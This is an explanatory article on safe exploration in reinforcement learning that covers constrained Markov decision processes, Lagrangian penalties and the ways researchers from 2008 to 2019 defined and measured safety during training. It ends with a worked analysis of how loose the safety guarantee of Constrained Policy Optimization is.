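# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Definitions, Measures and Re-tests

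## What safe exploration is and how a training run is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the program that makes the decisions, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and gradually shifts toward behavior that gets higher numbers. Some of the actions it tries can do damage. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping that damage within bounds while the agent is still learning, and does not cover how the agent behaves after training.

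The problem hardly matters while training takes place in a simulator, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. But in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that developers would start training agents directly in the real world, because simulators have trouble reproducing complicated settings, especially those that involve people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the simulated robot tasks that came with the paper, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and hit a worker within reach. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but a system that works in more varied conditions cannot always have one.

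### A robot learning to cross a floor

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a marked goal on a floor painted with several forbidden zones. Nothing physically stops it from driving into a zone. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, which consists of its position, its speed, and its distance from the goal and from each zone. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as half speed ahead with a slight left turn. Each action brings a *reward*, here a small positive number when the robot has moved nearer the goal and a bonus when it arrives. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position to an end, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards.

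The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action, so the same state can lead to different actions. Training begins with random network weights. The robot follows this first policy for a *rollout*, a batch of one or more episodes. The learning algorithm then makes an *update*, a small change to the weights meant to make actions with good consequences more probable. The robot uses the updated policy for the next rollout, and a training run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The initial weights, the starting positions and the choice of actions all involve chance. The *seed* is the number that initializes these random choices, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds because the same algorithm can produce quite different results with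 each one.

The robot has to try things because it has no model of what its actions lead to. If it only repeated the best route so far, it would never find a shorter one, so its policy has to keep some randomness and take actions whose results are unknown. The network also starts with only sensor readings, without the engineer's knowledge of what the paint on the floor means. Unless someone supplies that knowledge in advance, the algorithm learns that a zone is bad from data in which the robot has driven into one.

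### Reward, cost and the constrained Markov decision process

The designer could tell the agent about the zones by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Much of the research instead uses a second signal, the *cost*, which in the simplest case is 1 on every step that the robot spends inside a zone and 0 on every other step. The sum over an episode, the *episode cost*, is then the number of unsafe steps. The designer also picks a *cost limit*, written *d*, the highest average episode cost that is acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the standard model since Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, puts these pieces together:

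$$\text{maximize }\, J_r(\pi)\, \text{ over all policies }\, \pi\, \text{ with }\, J_c(\pi)\le d$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

Here π is a policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over very many episodes under that policy. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost is at most *d*. Some papers give later steps less weight or use several costs, each with its own limit. Others limit the probability of harm or the cost of each step.

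Because the limit applies to an average, a single episode can exceed it. For example, if nine episodes have no unsafe steps and a tenth has 250, the average is 25 per episode, which meets a limit of 25.

A small calculation shows why it helps to keep cost apart from reward. Suppose the robot could learn three routes, and the designer will accept an episode cost of 25. The middle route is the one to want. Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty, a price that the designer chooses before training and charges for each unsafe step:

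| Route | Return | Episode cost | Score at price 0.1 | Score at price 0.2 | Score at price 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the zones | 30 | 80 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Along their edges | 22 | 25 | 19.5 | 17 | 14.5 |
| Wide detour | 18 | 10 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

At a penalty of 0.1 the dangerous route scores best, and at 0.3 the detour does. Only a penalty between about 0.15 and 0.27 makes the middle route score best, and to find that range the designer would need the returns and costs of all three routes, which training was supposed to discover. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the range but leaves the limit of 25 unchanged. Ray and colleagues note more generally that no one can check before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. They add that a fixed penalty, even if it eventually yields a safe policy, does nothing to meet a safety requirement during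 training.

The straight route is a tempting policy, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines as one that earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit but exceeds that limit. If a task has no tempting policies, an agent can maximize reward and ignore cost. If it has any, each update that raises return may also move the agent toward the zones.

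Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there makes an agent unsafe just as surely as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues agree that both must be specified. They reply that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. They offer this as a conjecture, and the CMDP itself does not protect against a badly chosen cost.

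### The Lagrangian method, and which data an algorithm learns from

The *Lagrangian method* keeps the idea of a price but lets the algorithm find it. It trains the policy to maximize $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where λ (lambda) is the current price of an unsafe step, and after each rollout it also adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

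The term $\hat{J}_c$ is the average episode cost in the latest rollout, and η (eta) is a small step size. The penalty weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops under zero. The robot on the straight route has a measured cost of 80. With a limit of 25, a step size of 0.001 and a current weight of 0.10, the weight rises by 0.001 × (80 − 25) = 0.055, to 0.155. At that weight, the route along the edges scores better. Once the robot follows it, the cost equals the limit and the weight stops changing. OpenAI describes the same procedure for a self-driving car, where the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the penalty for a collision rises until the car meets that rate.

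Real runs are rarely this smooth, because a policy needs many updates to respond to a change in the Lagrange multiplier, the weight the method puts on cost. The multiplier keeps rising in the meantime and overshoots, which makes the agent overcautious, and then falls until the agent is unsafe again. This is a long-standing complaint about the method, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists such instability as a broadly recognized challenge, even for algorithms with a single multiplier. The multiplier also reacts to cost that the robot has already incurred, so an agent that starts out unsafe has to break the limit before the method corrects it.

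Algorithms also differ in the data they learn from. An *on-policy* method updates the policy only with data that the current policy has just gathered, then discards that data. An *off-policy* method also learns from older steps, which it keeps in a replay buffer. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared five algorithms on a small navigation task. Its on-policy methods collected ten episodes for each round of updates, while its off-policy methods collected one and had a buffer of 50,000 steps.

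This choice affects safety. Ray and colleagues observe that a method without a buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. An off-policy method can learn from the same accident many times, but its stored costs come from earlier policies and may not reflect the current one, and it has little data at the start of training. In the comparison by Eckel and colleagues, the off-policy methods began with 5,000 random steps, which is at least 100 episodes on a task where episodes last at most 50 steps. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) presents an algorithm that limits the cost incurred while gathering data, but acknowledges that this control fails while cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

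### Three questions about one training run

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as maximizing reward while satisfying constraints "during training and deployment". That phrase covers several requirements that differ greatly in strictness, and papers often conflate them. In what follows, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_K$ are the successive policies in a training run, and $\pi_K$ is the finished one.

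One criterion applies only to the finished policy, which must satisfy $J_c(\pi_K)\le d$. The agent may do anything during training. Xu and colleagues call this safe deployment and take it as the default meaning of safe reinforcement learning in their survey.

Another test is whether the policies were safe on average during training, meaning that the mean of $J_c(\pi_1),\ldots,J_c(\pi_K)$ is at most *d*. A run can pass this test and fail the previous one if many low-cost policies earlier in training offset a final policy whose cost exceeds *d*.

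*Was every action during training safe?* The cost must be zero on every step the agent takes, a far stricter requirement than the other two. With a limit of 25 and 10,000 training episodes, a run that meets the limit exactly in every episode still contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

Between the average and the single action lies a further requirement, that each policy in turn meets the limit: $J_c(\pi_k)\le d$ for every *k*. Xu and colleagues reserve the name safe exploration for this one. To see how it differs from the average, let the expected episode cost alternate between 5 and 45, with a new policy for each episode and a limit of 25. The average is exactly 25, and yet every second policy exceeds the limit by 20. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found this gap in most of the theoretical guarantees for Lagrangian-type algorithms. Those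 guarantees bound the first of these two sums, and safety during learning depends on the second:

$$\sum_k \big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

In the first sum, an overcautious episode cancels a dangerous one. Over 10,000 episodes that alternate between the two, the first sum is zero and the second is 100,000. Müller and colleagues, who credit the observation to *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode, where driving too carefully in the next does not make up for the crash.

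Whether an algorithm seeks safety only after training or during it as well depends largely on how its designers wrote the constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sort algorithms by this distinction in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Those that limit total episode cost, the CMDP form, mostly seek safety after training, while those that try to guarantee it during training typically constrain every step.

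### Two runs with the same end

This example uses Ray and colleagues' settings for their simpler robots: a cost limit of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps, rollouts of 30 episodes, and 10 million training steps, or 10,000 episodes. Two hypothetical runs finish with the same policy, whose episode cost is 20. In run A, the penalty for an unsafe step starts at zero and rises slowly, and the robot spends 220 steps of each episode in the zones for the first 300 updates. In run B, the penalty is high enough from the start to hold the episode cost at 20.

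| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode cost, first 9,000 episodes | 220 | 20 |
| Episode cost, last 1,000 episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Average episode cost over training | 200 | 20 |
| Unsafe steps over training | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

A benchmark that tests only the finished policy gives the two runs the same score, although run A contains ten times as many unsafe steps. Averaged over training, run A is at eight times the limit, while run B meets it. Neither run is close to being safe in every action.

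The CMDP cannot separate the two runs either, because it defines only which policies are acceptable and which of those is best, and both runs produce the same policy. Ray and colleagues, who argued for making constrained reinforcement learning the standard framework, acknowledged that the model "does not, by itself" describe how to evaluate safe exploration or how to achieve it. They found no agreed method in earlier papers. Some groups had compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, and others had counted every entry into an undesired state. Ray and colleagues proposed scoring a run by its cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of training steps, alongside the return and cost of the finished policy.

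It is hard to require that every policy in training meet the limit, because which policies are safe depends on how the environment responds to actions, and the agent is exploring because it does not know that yet. *DOPE* (2021) adopts this strict requirement, so it assumes that the designer gives the agent a safe baseline policy before learning starts. With neural networks and no such help, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never follows an unsafe policy during training. Researchers therefore count the violations during training as well as those of the final policy.

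## 2008 to 2016: Fatal states, reversible mistakes and risk as definitions of safety

Before anyone can count violations, someone has to decide what a violation is. Between 2008 and 2016 researchers gave several answers, and these can disagree about the same action. To compare them, consider a robot that moves one square at a time along a row of four:

$$\text{Gravel} \;\rightleftarrows\; \text{Corridor} \;\rightleftarrows\; \text{Charger} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Storeroom}$$

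The robot starts at the charger. Driving onto the gravel damages its wheels and gives a reward of −5, while every other move gives 0. The robot can drive off the gravel again, but it cannot return from the storeroom because the door from the charger opens one way only. Nothing in the storeroom does any harm.

### Fatal transitions and the backup policy

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted learning agents to control industrial plants without damaging them. Their basic unit is the transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. A transition is *fatal* if *r* < τ, where τ (tau) is a threshold that the designer sets. Their terms for states follow from this:

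- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that might cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- Every other state is *safe*.

The agent must never make a fatal transition, so it must also keep out of supercritical states. Ray et al. and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* summarize this as a scheme in which humans label states safe or unsafe. In the original scheme, however, the designer supplies only the reward and the threshold, and each state's class depends on what can happen after it.

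The difference matters in BurnSim, the simplified gas turbine on which Hans and colleagues tested their method. Its state consists of the fuel level *f* and the "humming" *h*, a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent raises the fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone, and then

$$h_{t+1}=\max\Big(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\Big), \qquad r_t=4f_{t+1}^2-\Big(\frac{h_{t+1}-f_{t+1}/5}{5}\Big)^2$$

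with τ = −1. Arriving at a fuel level of 0.9 and humming of 4 earns a reward of about 2.7, far above the threshold. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, where the reward is about −2.0. All other choices also end in a fatal transition on the second step. The state is supercritical, and an agent that looked only at the next reward would notice too late.

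To avoid such states, Hans and colleagues give the agent two tools. A *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed over control to a *backup policy*, which leads back to familiar, safe states. A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup. If there is none, the agent can learn one by maximizing the worst reward still to come instead of the sum of rewards:

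$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\,\min\Big[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'}Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for the transition from *s* to *s′*. The agent then explores outward from its starting state, trying all the actions it considers safe at one level before moving to the next.

Hans and colleagues ran one experiment with a hand-written backup policy and one with a backup learned from 324 transitions made by a teacher. Neither run included a fatal transition, and both collected enough data to learn a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166. These results are encouraging but don't guarantee safety, because the safety function is an estimate fitted to data. They left larger state spaces and the analysis of the function's errors to later work.

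In the row of squares, with τ again at −1, the move onto the gravel is fatal, and the agent must never make it. The corridor is critical because the gravel is one move away. The move through the one-way door counts as safe because no fatal transition can follow it.

### Staying close to a known safe behavior

The backup policy returns in García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 2012. Their algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), treats a state as risky when it is unfamiliar. The agent keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. The risk of a state *s* depends only on its distance from the nearest stored state:

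$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j)<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when a *baseline policy* performs the task. The designer must provide this baseline, which has to be safe but can be far from optimal.

PI-SRL begins by copying the baseline. In an unfamiliar state the agent takes the baseline's action and stores it as a new case, and in a familiar state it repeats the action of the nearest case. Once the stored cases are good enough to imitate the baseline, the agent starts to explore by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action in familiar states. If this leads to an unfamiliar state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a familiar one.

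Only good episodes change the memory, namely those whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. From such an episode the agent stores the unfamiliar states it passed through. It also replaces a stored action with the noisy version if

$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)>0,$$

where *V* is the estimated return from a state and γ (gamma) is a discount on later rewards. The condition holds when the step turned out better than the memory predicted.

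García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter and tested several values in four simulated tasks:

| Task | What counts as a failure | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | No collisions, reward near the baseline's | 78.8 collisions on average in 500 trials, a shorter route |
| Pole balancing | Pole tilts more than 12° or cart leaves the track | Fewer failures, lower reward | 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, higher reward |
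| Helicopter hovering | Crash | No crashes, weak performance | A few crashes, near-optimal performance |
| Business management | Bankruptcy | No bankruptcies, weak performance | A few bankruptcies, the highest reward of the methods compared |

The gain from high noise was large. In the helicopter task, where scores are negative, the baseline averaged about −78,000 per episode and PI-SRL about −15,000 over 5,000 episodes of learning. An evolutionary algorithm that had won a 2009 competition on this task scored slightly better but crashed far more often. In all four tasks, though, PI-SRL had some failures in learning its best policies. García and Fernández acknowledge that the method is completely safe only while it copies the baseline.

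They advise starting with a very low σ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high. A designer who does this on real equipment may discover the right setting through accidents. Accidents can also happen when σ = 0. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering after the copying stage, the car hit the walls repeatedly even though the agent added no noise of its own.

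If the baseline in the row of squares only shuttles between the charger and the corridor, the gravel and the storeroom are both unfamiliar, and PI-SRL cannot tell them apart. It makes large departures from the baseline unlikely but does not forbid entering either place. A robot that ends up on the gravel can follow the baseline home, but the baseline cannot help a robot behind the storeroom door. Researchers have nevertheless continued to supply prior knowledge as a policy, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

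### Risk as a property of the return

PI-SRL defines risk differently from earlier work. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) defined the risk of a state as the probability that a policy starting there would end in an error state, such as a crash. An agent has to reach error states repeatedly to learn this probability. When García and Fernández ran Geibel and Wysotzki's method on the helicopter task, it learned the risk function only around episode 3,000, after which crashes became much rarer.

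Other researchers defined safety through the return alone. According to one view, an agent is safer if its return varies less from episode to episode. According to another, learning is safe if the expected return never falls from one policy to the next:

$$J_r(\pi_{k+1})\ \ge\ J_r(\pi_k)\quad\text{for every } k$$

Both are reasonable goals for a learning algorithm, but neither keeps the robot off the gravel. If it drives there exactly three times in every episode, its return is always −15 and the variance is zero. If the next policy drives there twice, the return improves to −10, but the gravel still damages the wheels. García and Fernández note more generally that a policy with little variance can carry a large risk. Ray and colleagues, who favor constraints, reject all such measures for the same reasons they reject a fixed penalty.

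### Being able to return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that most existing exploration algorithms had efficiency proofs that assumed an *ergodic* environment, meaning one where the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. Every mistake is reversible in such an environment, but a helicopter that is learning to fly cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore stopped assuming ergodicity and instead required the agent to act in ways that preserve it.

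The agent has a home state $s_0$ and a belief β (beta), a probability distribution over the ways its environment might respond to actions. It explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at time *T*, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\Big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

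*P* stands for the transition probabilities, which are uncertain and follow the belief β. $S_T$ is the agent's state at the moment of recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 otherwise. The left side is the agent's estimate of the probability that it gets home after the recall. The designer chooses δ (delta), the lowest acceptable probability.

The definition applies to policies because a list of safe states and actions would not be enough. Suppose that crossing a patch of sand strands the robot 1% of the time. One crossing meets a safety level of 0.95, but ten crossings lower the chance of getting home to about 0.90, even though each uses the same state and action. The return policy must also be a single policy for all the environments the agent considers possible. If the way home is equally likely to run left or right, and a wrong turn is final, a way home exists in either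 case, but the agent finds it only half the time.

In the row of squares, this definition reverses both of Hans and colleagues' verdicts. Driving onto the gravel is allowed, since the robot can always drive back. In an ergodic environment every policy is δ-safe, even one that drives the robot through painted zones all day. Going through the one-way door is forbidden, because if the recall comes at step ten and the robot has already gone through, it cannot return. If the robot assigns a 5% chance to the door locking behind it, the move has a return probability of 0.95, which is acceptable at δ = 0.90 but not at δ = 0.98.

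Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but that makes the agent somewhat more cautious than necessary. In a grid of cliffs that the agent could descend but not climb, their algorithm treated a 20% chance of getting stuck as if it were 40%.

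They also simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps. Without the safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy by 3,214. With the condition, the reduction was 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The safety condition therefore helped exploration on this terrain, but stricter settings helped less, and at δ = 1 safe exploration was no longer possible. A simpler version that planned with the average of the possible transition probabilities did as badly as having no safety condition, even at δ = 0.98.

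### Certifying a state before entering it

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) require the agent to avoid both damage and dead ends at every state it visits. They assume that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Danger depends on a measurable quantity, *q*(*s*), that must not fall below a threshold *h*. For a rover, *q* can be the drop in height from one square to the next, so a steep climb has a strongly negative value.

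The agent has to judge a state before it goes there, which is possible only if nearby states have similar values of *q*. Turchetta and colleagues model this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that uses the measurements taken so far to give an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for every state. The uncertainty is small near measured states and larger far from them. The interval μ ± √β·σ should contain the true value with high probability, where β is now a number that sets the width. Let $l_t(s)$ be the lower end of the interval after allowing for earlier measurements, *d* the distance between two states, and *L* the most that *q* can change per unit of distance. The states that pass the safety test are

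$$S_t=\big\{s:\ l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{ for some } s'\in\hat S_{t-1}\big\}$$

where $\hat S_{t-1}$ is the set the agent had already certified. If the threshold is 0, the lower bound at a certified state is 3 and *q* changes by at most 2 per meter, then every state within 1.5 meters passes.

Passing is not enough for a visit. The agent must also be able to reach the state in one step from the certified set, and to get back to that set by a path through states that pass the safety test:

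$$\hat S_t=S_t\cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$$

The agent picks the most uncertain of the certified states where a measurement might enlarge the certified set, takes the shortest safe path there, measures *q* and updates the model. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, within a finite number of measurements, certifies every state it could safely reach, up to a specified accuracy. The proof requires a set of safe states to start from, actions with known, deterministic results, and a correct assumption about how smoothly *q* varies.

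Their rover test used a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the threshold corresponded to a cautious 25°. In 525 rounds of measurement, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the slope limit, and it headed across the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. The test supports using the two requirements together, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem because the researchers relaxed the algorithm to make it explore faster. They fixed the width of the interval, so the algorithm aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run.

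The robot at the charger may now explore only the corridor, because the gravel fails the safety test and the storeroom has no way back.

### Good actions that cannot be undone

This is too strict if the storeroom holds the parcels that the robot is there to sort. Ray and colleagues, crediting Pecka and Svoboda (2014), object that a ban on irreversible actions excludes good ones as well as bad ones. For example, a robot built to weld parts together cannot separate them again. The designer could leave the parts out of the description of the state, so that "home" means only the robot's own position, but then the definition would no longer cover damage to the parts. The designer would again have to decide which changes matter.

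The omission can be serious. Under a definition that tracks only a factory arm, striking a worker counts as reversible because the arm can swing back to its starting position.

Ergodicity is more useful where nobody can list the hazards in advance. Hans and colleagues need a reward that drops when something breaks, and Turchetta and colleagues need a measurable quantity and a threshold for it. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition requires only a belief about where actions lead. They compare it to a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift back up. The skier does not need to know what is in the valley, and a rover can avoid a crater it cannot climb out of even if no one has marked the crater as dangerous. The same condition covers both crashes and falls into pits, because the agent cannot get back from either. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some problems in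 robotics. Ergodicity can also be combined with a list of known hazards, since Moldovan and Abbeel's method accepts an additional limit on the probability of leaving a set of states and actions that the designer has declared safe.

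## 2017 to 2019: Constrained Policy Optimization and its re-test in Safety Gym

Moldovan and Abbeel's grids and Turchetta and colleagues' maps of Mars had few enough states for a computer to check each one. That is impossible for a four-legged robot whose state consists of dozens of positions, joint angles and speeds. By 2017, researchers were training such robots with neural networks that had thousands of weights. For this setting, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) returned to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and aimed at one of its stricter versions, in which every policy during training meets the cost limit.

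The 2017 paper "Constrained Policy Optimization" presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Two years later the paper's lead author, Joshua Achiam, helped to test CPO on 18 new tasks in Safety Gym, and it exceeded the constraint limit on nearly all of them.

### Predicting the cost of a policy

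The Lagrangian method raises its price for unsafe steps after the agent has already exceeded the limit. CPO tries to estimate the cost of a new policy before the agent runs it. For this it uses the *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$, the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and only then goes back to its current policy. Later costs count for less: a cost *t* steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount γ is a number slightly below 1. The difference in cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy π is then

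$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

This equation is exact, but it averages over the states the new policy would visit, and the agent has no data on those yet. CPO instead uses the states the current policy visited in the latest rollout. This gives a *surrogate*, an estimate used in place of the true cost.

A small example shows what the substitution leaves out. Suppose a robot drifts toward a forbidden zone in 10% of episodes and enters it in 10% of those, so it enters the zone in 1 episode out of 100. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 20%, the true figure becomes 4 in 100, but the surrogate gives 3. The surrogate includes the extra drifting at the old chance of entry and the higher chance of entry at the old frequency of drifting, but it omits the combined effect of the two increases. If the new policy raises both probabilities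 to 50%, the surrogate predicts 9 entries in 100 episodes and the true number is 25. The estimate is therefore accurate only for small changes to the policy.

### The trust region and the update

CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the distance between two policies by their *KL divergence*, which is zero if they choose every action with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. The policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most δ form the *trust region*. (Here δ is a step size and has nothing to do with Moldovan and Abbeel's δ.) The idea comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward alone. CPO adds the predicted cost as a second condition:

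$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

$A_r$ is the same kind of advantage for reward. CPO considers only policies that are close to the current one and whose predicted cost does not exceed the limit, and picks the one with the best predicted reward.

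Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of weights would take too long, so CPO simplifies it again. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the change in the weights, Δθ, and the divergence as a quadratic function:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+b^{\top}\Delta\theta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta$$

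The vectors *g* and *b* give the rates at which reward and cost change with each weight. *H* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to a change in the weights.

Take a network with only two weights and let *x* and *y* be the changes to them. Reward rises by 3 per unit of *x* and 4 per unit of *y*. Cost rises by 10 per unit of *y* and does not depend on *x*. The trust region is the circle *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1, and the cost limit is 25. What CPO does depends on the cost it has just measured:

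| Measured cost | Condition for meeting the limit | Update (*x*, *y*) | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | *y* ≤ 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 23 | +5 |
| 19 | *y* ≤ 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 25 | +4.8 |
| 40 | *y* ≤ −1.5 | (0, −1) | 30 | −4 |

At a cost of 15, the best update for reward also meets the limit of 25, so the constraint has no effect. At 19, the same update would raise the cost to 27, so CPO turns the update toward *x* just enough to bring the cost to 25. Subtracting a penalty of 0.175 per unit of cost from the reward would produce the same update. CPO recalculates this penalty from scratch for each update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty a little after each rollout.

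At 40, no policy in the trust region is good enough. CPO then ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$\Delta\theta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

Achiam and colleagues included this step because they expected CPO to make bad updates occasionally. As a precaution, CPO also checks each update against the surrogate itself, without the straight-line simplification, and shortens it until the predicted cost is acceptable. In most experiments, the researchers also trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added this probability to the cost. This *cost shaping* gives the agent a margin of safety, because the shaped cost is never lower than the real one and starts to rise before the robot reaches the danger.

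### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee concerns the error in the surrogate. Achiam and colleagues first show that if two policies choose slightly different actions, the states they visit can differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in their action probabilities. The trust region keeps that average difference below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. They multiply these two factors by ε, the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, and by the 1/(1 − γ) in front of the surrogate. The result is

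$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a change in behavior affects the cost of many later steps and also changes which states the agent is in during those steps.

With a discount of 0.99, a step size of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. So if the limit is 25, the bound allows a cost of about 165. An ε of 0.1 is modest, because even in the worst state the new policy's choice of action adds only a tenth of an unsafe step to the expected discounted cost.

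If each unsafe step costs 1, then the discounted cost of an endless episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), even if every step is unsafe. That gives something to compare the bound with:

| Discount | Highest possible discounted cost | Excess over the limit that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 563 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound holds for every policy, including one that spends all its time in the forbidden zones. Achiam and colleagues used 0.995 in all their experiments, with a step size of 0.01 and limits between 0.1 and 10. Comparing the bound with a limit of 25 understates how loose it is, because 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 have a discounted cost of only about 2.5 at 0.99.

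Reducing the step size δ tightens the bound slowly, because the worst-case excess is proportional to the square root of δ. To reduce that excess from 140 to 2.5, the designer would have to make δ about 3,100 times smaller, and training would make very little progress. Achiam and colleagues knew of this trade-off. They also derived an update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost, which keeps each policy within the limit provided the first policy meets it. They did not use it because its steps would be too small at discount factors close to 1.

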